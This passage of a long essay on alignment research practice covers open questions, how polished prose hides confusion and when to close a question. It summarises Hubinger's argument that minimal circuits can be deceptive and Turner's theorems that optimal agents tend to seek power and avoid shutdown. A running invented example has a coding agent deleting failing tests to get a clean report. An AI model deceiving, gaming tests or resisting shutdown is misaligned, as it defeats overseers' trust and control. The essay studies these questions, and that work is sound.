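Readers left 70 comments, several of which addressed the definition of a daemon. One reader proposed defining it as a circuit that does more optimizing than its problem requires, then gave a counterexample. Suppose the task is to predict an agent that pursues a goal with some random error. The smallest adequate circuit won't store the errors, so it will pursue the goal more efficiently than the agent does, and the definition would count it as a daemon.

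Another comment led to a distinction that readers still found useful when they reviewed the post later. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans mostly pursue things that used to help with that, such as tasty food and friends. A small circuit might also pursue subgoals directly, because this takes less computation than reasoning from the final goal. It would then keep pursuing them even where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed, and separated these "upstream" daemons from "downstream" ones, which do what the search rewards as a means to some further end. His intuition about leaving out the extra reasoning applied only to downstream daemons.

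A LessWrong moderator who promoted the post saw gradual progress in the comments but no clear breakthrough. Sixteen months later, Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) gave a fuller answer, arguing that a minimal circuit can be deceptive if two assumptions hold.

1. Take a varied set of tasks, such as "classify this image, given this training data". Assume that the smallest circuit that does well enough on average works by searching for a good policy for each task and then running it.
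2. Assume that for at least one of the tasks, this search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task, which begins by picking a small task at random and then stays within it.
4. A circuit does well enough on the large task exactly when it does well enough on average across the small ones. The smallest circuit is therefore the same in both cases.
5. That circuit runs a deceptive policy when the large task begins with the bad case. So there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

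Christiano's intuition fails here because the pressure to be small removes unnecessary reasoning only from the outer circuit, which does the searching, and not from whatever that circuit finds.

One commenter noticed that the proof doesn't depend on what "deceptive" means, so any other property could take its place. This let Hubinger avoid the obstacle that Christiano had considered most serious, but the argument now rests on the two assumptions, and readers questioned the first. One asked why the smallest circuit would search for a policy when it could have the right one built in. Hubinger replied that with enough different tasks, storing the answers takes more circuitry than learning them. His example was finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to imagine a faster method than stepping downhill. The reader accepted that a stored table would fail there, but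 still expected good built-in rules to beat a general search.

In June 2021 Christiano called the argument a "reasonably convincing negative answer" and asked a new question. Does the search for small circuits itself cause the deception, or does the deception always come from some other search inside the circuit? If the outer search isn't the cause, one could perhaps apply the same precautions to the inner search. Hubinger had already named the difficulty "forwarding the guarantee", and by September 2022 another author had published a post about attempts to overcome it.

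Commenters supplied a failed definition, a useful distinction and several proposed counterexamples, all of which a reader could write in an evening. The argument that changed Christiano's mind came from Hubinger, who did the work at OpenAI with Christiano as his mentor and could ask him what he meant.

### Surveys and lists of puzzles

A survey can supply much of the context that a single post leaves out. *Embedded Agency*, the survey by Demski and Garrabrant that includes the five-and-ten problem, groups its puzzles under four headings: how an agent inside the world makes decisions, how it models a world larger than itself, how it can trust a more capable successor, and how it keeps its own parts from working against it. Christiano's daemons belong under the last. A reader of one puzzle can see from the others why Demski and Garrabrant care about it.

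One LessWrong reader had known for some time that MIRI worked on decision theory but not why, and had assumed that the puzzles were faults MIRI expected to find in future AI systems. Yudkowsky explained in an essay that MIRI studied them because they expose confusions that need basic theory. The survey, which the reader described as a "list of confusions in want of better concepts", gave concrete examples. Another reader replied that they had learned this earlier from comments in unrelated threads, where a newcomer would be unlikely to look.

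Wentworth thought the survey had brought researchers much closer to agreeing on what a solution would look like, though not all the way. Few people can write such a survey, but a newcomer with a question about actions an agent won't take can link to this one and use the post for what is new.

A list can also be very short. In September 2023 Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, published a set of puzzles titled "UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever", which takes about a minute to read. It has 56 comments and 230 points, the highest score on LessWrong's *Open Problems* page, which collects posts of this kind. Christiano's question has 84 points. Dai could be brief because many readers already knew the theory and had reason to take notice when its originator found it puzzling.

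### LessWrong's Open Questions feature

LessWrong has tried to make such questions easier to ask. In *Upcoming* (2018), the site's developers announced a format called Open Questions, in which users would post questions and others would write detailed answers. They hoped for the rigour of MathOverflow, where mathematicians answer one another's research questions, but in areas where answers are less clear-cut. Progress might mean replacing a question or breaking it into smaller ones.

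The developers had several reasons for creating a separate format for questions. Authors usually wrote about whatever interested them, without knowing whether anybody else cared, while a question shows that at least one person wants the answer. New users might find asking a question less daunting than writing an essay. Readers also tended to vote for posts that had taught them something, which put questions at a disadvantage. When a question attracted attention, the answer was scattered through a thread perhaps five times as long as necessary. The developers wanted someone to condense it into a single answer that others could cite years later.

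They were less sure how to decide when a question had been answered. Their provisional rule let the person who asked it mark the answer that best fitted what they had meant. This is awkward for a confused author, because the best reply may show that they had not meant anything definite. One user suggested a tree in which anybody could split a question into smaller ones for other people to answer, and gave the example of (2+3)×(4+5) + 6×7, which splits easily into parts. Few questions in agent foundations split so easily, because the author often does not know a good way to split them.

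The feature appeared in December 2018. Two years later Ruby wrote that it had not met the team's highest hopes, which were that full-time researchers at places such as MIRI and AI Impacts would hand parts of their work to volunteers, who would return days, weeks or even months later with excellent answers. Ruby thought one of the main reasons was that context is hard to convey: why a question is interesting, what kinds of answer would be useful and how to go about finding them. The author has to explain at least a large part of a research project, and in the worst case the reader needs months or years of study. The same problem had come up repeatedly when he interviewed researchers.

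People did use the format for discussion. In January 2019, a developer's question about the open problems in human rationality drew 93 comments. This fits Ruby's explanation, because writing a comment takes much less background than a month of research. He proposed grouping questions into research agendas, so that one explanation of the background, the methods and the kind of answer wanted could cover them all.

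### Questions from unknown authors

Shimi says he is better at finding and expressing problems than at solving ones that others have stated cleanly. He thought Wentworth's account left out that solving an established problem earns respect, while writing one down doesn't. He found it "ridiculously hard" for someone without a reputation to make people care about a new problem, or even to learn what they thought of it. Well-known researchers could get attention but are busy with their own research, while newcomers have more time but censor themselves or hear nothing back.

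Grace, Christiano and Dai were all established when they posted, so their experience is a poor guide to what a newcomer should expect. A lack of replies doesn't show that a question is bad. Five of the posts on LessWrong's page have no comments, including Nanda's introduction to 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, which has 108 points. It may work better for a newcomer to send the question to two or three people who have written about the same topic and ask each one something specific, such as whether a definition fails in an obvious way.

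### Questions that AI models can help with

Since 2025, AI models have helped with some posted questions. The clearest example in agent foundations concerns a conjecture by Wentworth and David Lorell, who work together on how different minds could come to share concepts. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they consider two agents that make the same predictions about the world but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when one agent is guaranteed to be able to express its latents in terms of the other's, and show that this holds for a class they call natural latents.

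Suppose that two thermometers hang in the same room. Their readings agree because both depend on the temperature. Anyone who knows the temperature learns nothing about one reading from the other, and either reading is enough to work the temperature out. For two observations X and Y and a latent Λ, the definition requires three quantities, measured in bits, to be close to zero:

- I(X;Y|Λ), the information that X and Y still carry about each other once Λ is known
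- I(Λ;X|Y), what X adds about Λ for someone who already knows Y
- I(Λ;Y|X), what Y adds about Λ for someone who already knows X

A latent that meets these conditions is called stochastic because it can contain randomness of its own. A deterministic natural latent must meet a stricter condition, that X alone and Y alone each nearly determine Λ. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists with a comparable error, and they offered a bounty for a proof. If the stochastic latent had an error of ε, an error of 2ε or 3ε for the deterministic one would be fine.

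This request is much better defined than Christiano's or Grace's, but it was still hard to meet. Four months later, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the pair announced a proof of their own, then found an invalid step they could not repair. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes an attempt by other researchers, who found counterexamples to one step and a bug in their mathematical software, but no proof. They guessed that an automated theorem prover might prove the result within a year or two.

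A new proof appeared a year after the faulty one. A commenter on the result reported that Anthropic's model Fable had reduced the original bound to 698. If that number multiplies ε, as the 2 and 3 did in the bounty, the bound is still far larger than Wentworth and Lorell first hoped, though a model can keep lowering it.

In the same discussion, someone who said the mathematics was over their head posted a claimed counterexample from Claude Opus 5 to a sharper conjecture, which put an exact cap on the error. Let X be a fair coin flip, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong with probability q. The latent V shows X with probability λ and is otherwise blank. The three quantities are then (1−λ)·I(X;Y), λ·h(q) and 0, where h(q) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the copy is wrong. These values follow from the definitions in a few lines, but showing that no deterministic latent stays within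 the cap takes more work.

The person who posted the answer didn't need to understand the problem, because other readers could check the answer. Ruby's difficulty with context matters much less for a question like this, since the definitions contain nearly everything a solver needs. The same is true of an open problem from COLT, a learning theory conference, that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved in late 2025 without help from researchers.

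People can check only what they think to check. An earlier comment on the bounty described a case in which the obvious deterministic latents all had errors above 5ε, and the models o3 and Claude Opus 4 agreed on the arithmetic. The commenter acknowledged that the conclusion also depended on no other kind of latent being better, which the arithmetic could not establish.

There seems to be no similar case for a question like Grace's. A model can answer it in seconds, but readers who disagree about what the question means will also disagree about whether the answer is right. An author can look within the confusion for a smaller question with a checkable answer, and try it on a model before asking strangers to spend time on it. The imaginary researcher could ask for an experiment on which her two explanations predict different results. If a model proposes one, she can run it the same afternoon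 and then focus her post on what she means by "aim".

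## How polished prose hides remaining confusion

The researcher will probably revise her post about the coding agent before she publishes it, and revising can remove the signs that something in it is still unclear. Residual confusion is confusion that survives in a finished text that reads as if the matter were settled. Readers of such a text don't know that a question is still open, and after a few weeks the author may not know either.

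### Transitions in place of inferences

In a note from January 2025, Tan argues that writers always leave things out and rely on readers to fill them in, because a text that stated everything would be far too long. Tan gives the example "John went to the restaurant. He ordered a burger." Readers assume that "he" is John, that he ordered after he arrived, and that the burger came from that restaurant, though the writer states none of this. Mathematicians also leave things out when they use a lemma without proving it again.

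Readers readily fill gaps in arguments, so a missing step, though not a fault in itself, can go unnoticed. "The agent restated the rule, so it knew that the test was right" reads smoothly because the reader assumes that anything able to restate a rule can also apply it. The author can make the same assumption on every rereading without noticing it.

Essays also need links between ideas that aren't directly connected. In a footnote to *Good Writing*, the essayist Paul Graham (2025) observes that ideas are shaped like trees while essays are linear. Two neighbouring paragraphs may therefore come from different branches, and a phrase such as "this means that" will make the transition read smoothly even if the second doesn't follow from the first. Graham finds that a point he inserts late often spoils the flow, sometimes beyond repair, but an awkward transition may accurately reflect how loosely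 the ideas are connected.

### When a topic feels clear enough to stop

In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers an explanation of why authors stop looking for such gaps. Nobody can investigate everything to the end, so people need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough. Nguyen suggests that they often go by feeling, continuing while they feel confused and moving on to something more pressing once the matter feels clear.

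He uses "clarity" to mean only the experience that usually accompanies understanding but can also occur without it. He distinguishes two parts of this experience, both pleasant. In a "cognitive epiphany", information that did not fit before suddenly fits. "Cognitive facility" is the ease that follows, when a person can quickly sort new cases, see connections and produce explanations.

Nguyen is mostly concerned with people who fake clarity to manipulate others. A conspiracy theory makes almost anything easy to explain, and one flat-Earth believer told CNN that the universe was "now more manageable". The theory's inventors only have to make it feel clear until people stop examining it, even if it is wrong. But Nguyen also describes environments that cause trouble without anyone intending it, such as an excellent pastry shop for someone trying to eat well. Authors can create such an environment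 for themselves by rereading their own terms and categories until every case seems to have its place.

Experiments on fluency, the ease with which people process information, support part of this account. Nguyen reports that people are more likely to believe a statement if it is in a more legible font or if they have met the idea before, although he doesn't give the size of either effect. He also cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who concluded that trusting fluency works well when people meet more true statements than false ones, and works better as the share of true statements grows. Students of an established science mostly meet true statements. But a newcomer to agent foundations may hear "goal" and "optimization" in dozens of unsettled claims, and the familiar words could make the next claim easier to accept. The reading experiments described earlier suggest that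 newcomers also can't rely on their own sense of how well they have understood a text.

Nguyen presents his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more evidence. He discusses the philosopher J. D. Trout, who wants scientists to ignore the feeling of understanding and rely on successful predictions. Nguyen allows that this may suit science as a project of many generations, but individuals still have to decide quickly what to think about next, as a researcher does when she chooses which item on her confusion list to reopen. Trout's advice is also hard to follow when a theory predicts little. Nguyen points out that people can recognize a bad theory of bridge-building when bridges fall down, while claims about morality have no such test. Many claims about what a goal is also lack one so far.

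Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, argues that the experience of something seeming clear can sometimes compel belief and do epistemic damage. Philosophers had previously mostly asked how that experience can justify a belief.

### What the finished paper leaves out

An author can also hide confusion by following the usual format. In his BBC talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the Nobel Prize-winning biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that it is, because papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work. He was not accusing scientists of misreporting or misinterpreting facts.

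In the traditional biology paper, the results section presents a stream of facts without discussing what they mean, as if the author's mind had been an empty vessel. Only in the discussion does the author pretend to ask whether the facts add up to anything. Medawar traced this to a belief he associated with John Stuart Mill, that theories grow out of innocent observation. He had three objections to it:

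- Nobody observes without prejudice, because what people notice depends on what they have noticed before.
- Discovering an idea and testing it are separate acts, and Mill confused them.
- Nobody can arrive with certainty at a generalization that contains more information than the observations behind it.

Medawar argued that scientists actually begin with a guess, and that the guess determines which experiments they do and which observations they treat as relevant. He wanted them to put the discussion first and to stop being ashamed of how their ideas arise.

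He admitted to some exaggeration and offered no survey of papers or notebooks. But Howitt and Wilson still thought his question worth taking up half a century later, in *Revisiting “Is the scientific paper a fraud?”* (2014), which dates the talk to 1963. They say his main concern was that the format is so rigid that readers get a sanitized version of how scientists reach a conclusion.

Medawar's remedy would only partly help with confusion. A paper that opens with its hypothesis can still omit the puzzle that led to it and the guesses that failed, which is what Soares regretted about his own papers. The omission is often harmless. By Medawar's distinction, a test can be sound however the idea arose, and a reader can check the five-and-ten proof without knowing who was confused about it first. But it matters when the omitted confusion is unresolved. If the researcher doesn't mention that she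 once suspected a misreading, readers won't learn that she never fully ruled it out.

In a note from June 2025, Tan describes writing his papers in two phases. He first puts in every experiment and figure, in chronological order if necessary. Then he works out what he can claim, gives each claim a paragraph and each important claim a figure, and moves details to the appendix. By the end he usually realizes that he needs to repeat an experiment or design a new one. Arranging a paper around its claims can therefore expose missing evidence, but it also removes the history of the work, which an author can preserve by keeping the first version.

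### Writing to be safe from criticism

Authors sometimes leave out their doubts because they are afraid to admit them. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner recalls that he began alignment research unsure of his credentials and decided to become respected first, because other people's feedback was a better guide than his own taste. He came to care about respect more than he had expected. He worried about winning arguments and about readers using one careless point to discredit a whole post.

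Turner saw the harm in this when Quintin Pope asked him why neuroscientists do not wirehead themselves. After a few days Turner suspected that Pope's theory could be right, and realized he had kept himself from thinking so because it seemed insufficiently sceptical. He decided to promote the theory even though he thought there was about a 95% chance he would end up looking a little silly. He writes that in the past he would have waited until he had worked out the parts he did not understand, an attitude he calls "Cowardice and social anxiety, dressed up as prudence and skepticism."

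When an author waits in this way, readers see nothing for months and then get a text that leaves out the doubtful parts, which a colleague could have helped with.

Turner also describes doubts he had not admitted even to himself. When he became more hopeful about alignment, he lost confidence in several older approaches, although he had learned nothing specific against them. He suspects he had not wanted to admit how confused he was, and had clung to the belief that the older ideas could work. Once he had a different reason for hope, it felt safe to give them up. Earlier drafts won't show doubts like these, because the author never wrote them down. A dated estimate of how likely each approach is to succeed might reveal them, because a sudden drop without new evidence would need explaining.

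This is one person's recollection, and Turner is unsure about the second part. Preparing for objections can also improve a text, as Darwin's "golden rule" suggests. But an anxious author can avoid objections much more easily by making the vulnerable claim too vague to attack.

### The case for polish

Graham thinks that writing that sounds good is more likely to be right, meaning that it says true things, draws the conclusions that matter most, and develops each of them far enough. He argues that if sound and ideas were unrelated, anyone who pushed hard on one would eventually have to sacrifice the other. But he says he never has to choose between the sentence that sounds best and the one that best expresses the idea.

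While laying out his first book, Graham noticed that whenever he rewrote a section because it ran one line over the page, he preferred the shorter version. He compares this to shaking a bin of objects. The shakes are arbitrary, but gravity only lets the objects settle more tightly. Similarly, an author will not accept a revision that makes a passage less true. Smooth text also makes errors easier to find when rereading, and Graham may reread part of an essay 50 or 100 times, checking whether anything feels wrong.

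A LessWrong post also called *Good writing* finds the claim plausible but asks how often it holds, how large the effect is, and whether authors could improve their ideas more by spending the time differently. It adds that high standards may put people off writing at all. The post's author wished for examples where fixing the flow had fixed the idea. Graham does mention one, in which two neighbouring paragraphs of his essay shared several phrases. The repetition annoyed him, and when he went to remove it, he found a problem in the ideas. He doesn't show the earlier version, so readers can't judge how serious the problem was.

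Graham limits his claim to writing that develops ideas, which excludes reports on an experiment or a machine. He also concedes that a liar can write something beautiful and false by reasoning well from false premises. Prose that sounds good is therefore better evidence of internal consistency than of truth, though he adds that the two converge if the writer is honest. He gives honest but confused writers too much credit. The designer of the five-and-ten agent could describe it honestly and in flawless prose while relying on a false premise. The comparison with gravity has the same weakness, because writers can reject a less truthful revision only if they can tell it is less truthful.

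An invented example shows how much of Graham's claim can be true. Suppose a draft contains 100 steps. Of the 75 sound steps, 60 read well and 15 are awkward. Of the 25 faulty ones, 10 read well and 15 are awkward. Half of the awkward steps are faulty, compared with one in seven of those that read well, so an awkward step is a good place to look for a mistake. An author who rethinks every awkward step repairs those 15 faults, while one who only improves the wording leaves them in place and makes them harder to find.

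| | Sound steps | Faulty steps | Awkward steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 75 | 25 | 30 |
| After rethinking the awkward steps | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| After rewording the awkward steps | 75 | 25 | 0 |

Both finished drafts read well throughout, and a reader can't tell them apart by how they sound. Graham seems to be the first kind of author, since he describes asking himself what he means to say whenever a sentence sounds wrong. But even the better draft still has ten faults that sounded right from the start, so further revision for sound won't find them.

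In a research log, a clumsy sentence is often an accurate description of a muddle. Graham's claim that clumsy writing usually contains wrong ideas may well be true of finished essays, but it is bad advice for a log. An edit for style would have removed Tekofsky's "MAGIC LEAP", which marked the place in her argument that needed work.

### Mathematics as a form of polish

Mathematical symbols can make a confused idea look finished even better than good prose can. In an undated description of his research method, Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, advises against formalizing ideas too early because the author's confusion will produce "useless math-y sludge". He later added that, as of 2024, the page no longer described his practice, though he did not necessarily renounce its examples.

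In *Traps of formalization in deconfusion*, Shimi (2021) explains why formalizing is tempting. He trained in theoretical computer science, where he could check a solution and be nearly certain that it would hold up. When an informal argument about agents fails, turning to equations is a relief. The researcher makes up a definition and explores its properties, which looks and feels like real work, but never properly checks whether the definition fits the original concept. Shimi did this himself with goal-directedness, as Wentworth pointed out to him. He had even written a post arguing that he didn't need to look at applications of the concept, but later decided he was wrong.

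Shimi also warns against borrowing mathematicians' standards. An elegant definition that drops a crucial detail is worse than a messy one that keeps it. Extending a concept to every topological space gains little if the concept only ever applies in Euclidean space. He finds that most work of this kind needs only basic tools such as graphs and probability distributions, with one named exception, infra-Bayesianism, which uses much heavier mathematics.

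The reply to these warnings is that formalizing a concept tests whether you understand it. One LessWrong commenter argued to Shimi that people who have really cleared up a concept should need little further effort to formalize it, and should be able to write a computer program that has the property in question. The program may be useless, but writing it shows whether they understand the concept as well as they think. Some formal work that looks premature would then be a check on the researcher's progress. Shimi agreed with almost all of this but maintained that many applications do not require a complete formalization.

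Turner's record supports both sides. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he regrets staying with familiar problems because producing new theorems felt good, whether or not they mattered. But he also counts as a success his theoretical work on instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as power. In 2019 he felt that it should be possible to prove and formally understand this tendency, but it was still a mystery to him, which his papers on the subject then resolved.

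Someone who tries to write a definition and can't has found a gap, but someone who succeeds may have defined a different concept from the one that caused the trouble. A formal version exposed the fault in the five-and-ten agent because everyone already agreed that it should take the $10. People agree on far fewer cases of goal-directedness, so researchers can prove theorems from a bad definition of it for a long time without noticing the fault.

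Formalizing is therefore safest when the researcher already has cases that could prove the definition wrong. In a comment on Shimi's post, Wentworth said he did not expect to clear up a concept with fewer than three applications, which he compared to triangulating a point on a map. He looks for examples that feel as different as possible but still seem to involve the same phenomenon. The right time to formalize also depends on the person. Shimi warns people who, like him, reach for equations too quickly, but he encourages philosophers and social scientists to build more simple models.

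### Text that a language model helped to write

A language model can produce smooth transitions for an author who has not worked out how the ideas connect. LessWrong's first rules on AI writing, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), let established users use AI as a writing assistant but barred first-time writers from submitting any AI text. LessWrong also told authors to spend at least one minute on every 50 words and to leave out any information they did not understand or had not verified.

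The moderators replaced those rules in March 2026 with *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must now put text that a model wrote or substantially revised in a block labelled with the model's name. They don't have to label light edits, or facts and arguments they found with a model's help but wrote up themselves. The site automatically rejects posts if the text outside these blocks scores too high on an AI detector.

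The moderators take one of their reasons from *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), which argues that readers want to engage with the thinking behind a text as well as its words. They think this matters whether or not a model has such thoughts, because the text still misinforms readers about what its supposed author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author may have to admit that they didn't write the sentence and aren't confident of it.

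Their other reason is that models editing a text rephrase, add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change the meaning, and writers often miss the changes because they skim prose in the models' typical style. This is especially damaging to a statement of confusion, since most of its value is in the exact wording.

Nanda objected in the comments on the announcement. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's model Gemini turn it into prose in his own style, and edits the result. He suggested that authors could declare that they stood by a text as if they had written it themselves. A moderator replied that people, including some with long records on the site, are surprisingly bad at judging whether they do. Four posts that Nanda named as examples scored zero on the detector, and the moderators were happy with them, so a careful author can evidently avoid the problem.

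Another commenter, two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts, described a similar method with Claude and reported no unintended additions or omissions. They later corrected this, saying that the cleaned-up transcripts had turned out to be "basically useless" and that nearly every sentence needed replacing. The commenter mostly did not blame Claude, because the dictation itself had left out explanations that other readers would need. Those omissions were hard to notice for someone who already understood the points.

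In a separate discussion, a user arguing that screening for AI assistance was no longer useful posted a comment that Claude had condensed from a few fragments, and presented it as the better version. Readers found it emptier than the user's own paragraphs. One pointed out that it recommended looking for a signal of epistemic quality, when the problem under discussion was how to find one. The user reread the comment more closely and agreed, adding that model text seems good enough at first glance that people forget to criticize it as they would their own writing. In both cases, an intelligent author approved a text and changed their mind after rereading it more slowly.

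These are individual cases, and the moderators spend their days reading the worst submissions. A critic of the new rules replied that people also make careless mistakes and choose the wrong words without a model's help, that readers can ask for clarification in the comments, and that models help authors who are not native speakers of English. Better models may also stop changing the meaning of what authors write. But they will also remove the stale phrasing that alerted readers in the second case, without improving the author's understanding.

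Models can also help people find their confusion. In a note dated 7 June 2026, Tan describes an email that asked about his plans after his doctorate. He left it for about two weeks because answering seemed to require working out his whole future. After talking to Claude for a bit, he realized that he had added this "fake prerequisite" without noticing. The sender probably only wanted to know what he was excited to do and what he already knew for sure. Once he saw the question that way, he found it effortless to reply.

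Tan's prerequisite is a hidden assumption, a premise he relied on without noticing. A researcher could likewise assume, without noticing, that she has to define agency before she can say anything about a coding agent. Tan's story is about an email, though, and it doesn't show how much Claude contributed. Another LessWrong user found it helpful to talk to Claude about procrastination, but equally helpful to type the message and never send it, so for them, at least, the benefit came from writing.

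Talking to a model can also produce false clarity. In 2025 a LessWrong moderator estimated that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about a self-developing process they believed they had discovered while talking to a model, though a colleague's count was closer to eight. It is safer for a confused author to ask a model which terms in a draft have two meanings, or which step a sceptic would reject, than to ask it to explain what the draft means, because the first two questions leave the explanation for the author to write.

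### Checking a finished draft

Each way of hiding confusion suggests something to look for before publishing.

1. Find every "so", "therefore" and "this shows", and write out the premise that connects the two statements. If you can't, say in the draft that the step is a guess.
2. Read the draft beside the research log. A question that was open when you started writing should have an answer in the draft or still appear there as open, unless the argument no longer depends on it.
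3. Try each key term or formula on three very different cases, including one where you already know the right answer.
4. Look for claims that you cut or blurred because somebody might object. Restore the ones you believe, together with your doubts.
5. Ask why you are confident of each claim, and answer without consulting a model. Rewrite any sentence you can't defend.
6. Put the draft away for a day, write down its argument from memory, and compare the two.

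Only the last check has experimental support, and it is indirect, because the adults in the delayed-keyword experiments were judging other people's texts.

Suppose the researcher has drafted this paragraph for her post:

> The agent understood the shop's rule, since it restated the rule correctly in every run. It nevertheless deleted the test, which shows that its real aim was a clean report rather than a working program. A second experiment confirmed this. Once the report counted a deleted test as a failure, the agent stopped deleting tests. We can therefore expect coding agents to hide their mistakes whenever a report allows it.

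The paragraph is easy to read and sounds like a result. When she checks the wording, she finds that "since" depends on her untested premise that an agent able to restate a rule will also use it. "Confirmed" is also unjustified, because her other explanation predicts the same outcome. She uses "therefore" to go from one agent and one task to a claim about coding agents in general.

Her log shows that the agent deleted the test in 7 of the first 20 runs, but "it nevertheless deleted the test" suggests that it did so every time. She has never checked how the other 13 runs differed. The log also includes the obedient agent that took the new report as a request, which she left out because it weakened the ending. She can't say whether that agent would count as "aiming" at a clean report. Finally, she asks why she is confident that agents "hide their mistakes". She had written "delete failing tests",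 but a model changed the phrase when she asked it to tighten the paragraph. An agent can only hide a mistake that it knows about, and she has no evidence that this agent knew it had made one.

> I first thought the agent had misread the shop's rule. When I put the rule in its instructions, it restated the rule correctly in all 20 runs but still deleted the test in 7. A misreading now seems less likely, though the agent may be able to restate the rule without using it. I don't know what was different about the other 13 runs. When I changed the report to count a deleted test as a failure, the agent deleted nothing in 20 runs and repaired the program. I would expect this if the agent does whatever produces a clean report, even if that leaves the program broken, but also if it tries to do what I ask and took the new report as a request to leave tests alone. I have tried only one agent on one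 task.

The new version is about twice as long and has a weaker ending. It gives a reader at least three things to work on: the 13 runs, the untested step from restating a rule to using it, and the two explanations that predict the same result. She can still revise it to sound better, as long as she repeats the first check afterwards.

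## Deciding when a confusion is resolved or not worth pursuing

The researcher's rewritten post leaves at least three questions open, and her log contains older ones. If she never closes an entry, the log will become too long to review, but closing one too early hides a confusion as effectively as a smooth paragraph would. Four tests can help her decide when to close an entry, though each sometimes gives the wrong answer.

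### Tests for closing an entry

An author can close an entry when she can answer the question as she first wrote it or show that it rests on a mistake. Wentworth, for example, was looking for a market's utility function when he learned that even ideal markets need not have one. The author should reread her original wording, because it is easy to misremember a question as the one she managed to answer. It can also be too easy to call a question mistaken. The researcher could close the entry about the coding agent by writing "Programs don't want anything", but would still be unable to predict what the agent will do.

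She can also check whether her answer resolves the example that caused the trouble, but the answer may fit only that example. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that takes the $10 if it tries short proofs first, but can fail again when somebody makes the universe's program harder to predict. A better check is to try the answer on a case she had not thought of when she found it.

A researcher can also test an answer by showing a colleague the original entry and the proposed answer, without arguing for either, and asking whether the answer resolves the confusion. But a colleague who shares her assumptions may share her mistake, and conference reviewers can approve a theorem because it is correct and new without asking whether it answers her question. Getting no reply to a public post is little evidence either way, since newcomers find it hard to get any reply.

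The last test is whether the answer helps with whatever the author wanted it for. It comes from Shimi, who thinks people always clear up a confusion for some application, even if it is only to satisfy their curiosity. The test can mislead because a use may take years to appear, or because the author may later think of a purpose that the result happens to serve.

Suppose the researcher goes back to the original report, in which a deleted test does no harm, and tells the agent to leave the tests alone. In 20 runs it deletes nothing and repairs the program. An agent that cared only about a clean report should have kept deleting tests in some runs, so the result favours her other explanation, that it tries to do what she asks. The example that failed now works, and a colleague agrees with her reading. But she wrote in her post that she cared about jobs that produce no report, and she hasn't tried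 one. She closes the question about the test and opens a new entry about those jobs.

### Turner's theorems about power

Turner's theorems on instrumental convergence go back to a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who conjectured that AI systems with very different goals might all try to gain power. When Turner set out to prove this in 2019, he thought of power-seeking as something you know when you see it. That didn't help with awkward cases, such as a clown who steals millions of dollars from organized crime and then burns the money.

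He worked out his answer on very small problems. In one, an agent can take some candy now and keep it forever, or wait a turn and then choose for good between a chocolate bar and a hug. Nobody knows what the agent values, so each outcome gets a random reward between 0 and 1. The power of a state is how well an agent can do from there, averaged over all the rewards it might have:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

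V* is the total reward from following the best plan starting in state s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which Turner subtracts because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one turn later compared with the same reward now. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per turn.

An agent that has taken the candy has no choices left and can expect an average reward of 1/2. An agent that has waited can choose the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. If the agent is patient, waiting is also the best move for two-thirds of the possible rewards, because it leads to two of the three final outcomes. The definition also covers the clown, who gained power by stealing the money and gave it up by burning it. Asking whether he gained power overall was therefore a badly posed question.

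*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved a more general version by shuffling rewards among the states. If the three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, four of the six ways to assign them make waiting the best move for a patient agent. More generally, suppose that the futures open to an agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open to it after another, and that it cannot reach either set by a different route. Then at least as many shuffles favour the first action as the second. Researchers usually model shutdown as a single state with no exit, so most shuffles favour staying on.

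Turner had good reason to close his entry. He could answer his original question, and the clown no longer puzzled him. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, chose the paper for a spotlight talk and accepted a sequel the next year. He had also learned that the tendency has exceptions, which he had not intuited. With one lopsided distribution of rewards and an impatient agent, a dead end was the best choice about 91% of the time.

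It is less clear whether the work served its purpose. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner wished he had stopped working on power-seeking much earlier. When a commenter asked why, he suggested imagining someone later saying that alignment might not have been solved without that work, which he thought sounded unrealistic. The commenter found it plausible, since researchers might use the formal theory to build systems that have no incentive to seek power, or that seek it only within safe limits. The commenter had also often sent DeepMind researchers to the paper, because a formal conference paper was a much better reference for them than Omohundro's. Turner admitted that this exercise can make almost any research look unimportant, but he thought it was fair here.

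The paper can persuade people for good reasons only if it supports the conclusion they draw from it. Another LessWrong reader had argued that nobody should cite it as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk, even if a leading conference accepted it. Thorstad (2026) makes the case at length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The argument for catastrophe must show that AI agents would pursue power until they had permanently disempowered humanity, not just that power would help them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

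Thorstad also doubts that shuffling rewards reveals much about behaviour. An agent that values the candy most will take it, no matter how many shuffles make waiting the better choice. One could reply that training might easily have produced a different agent, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

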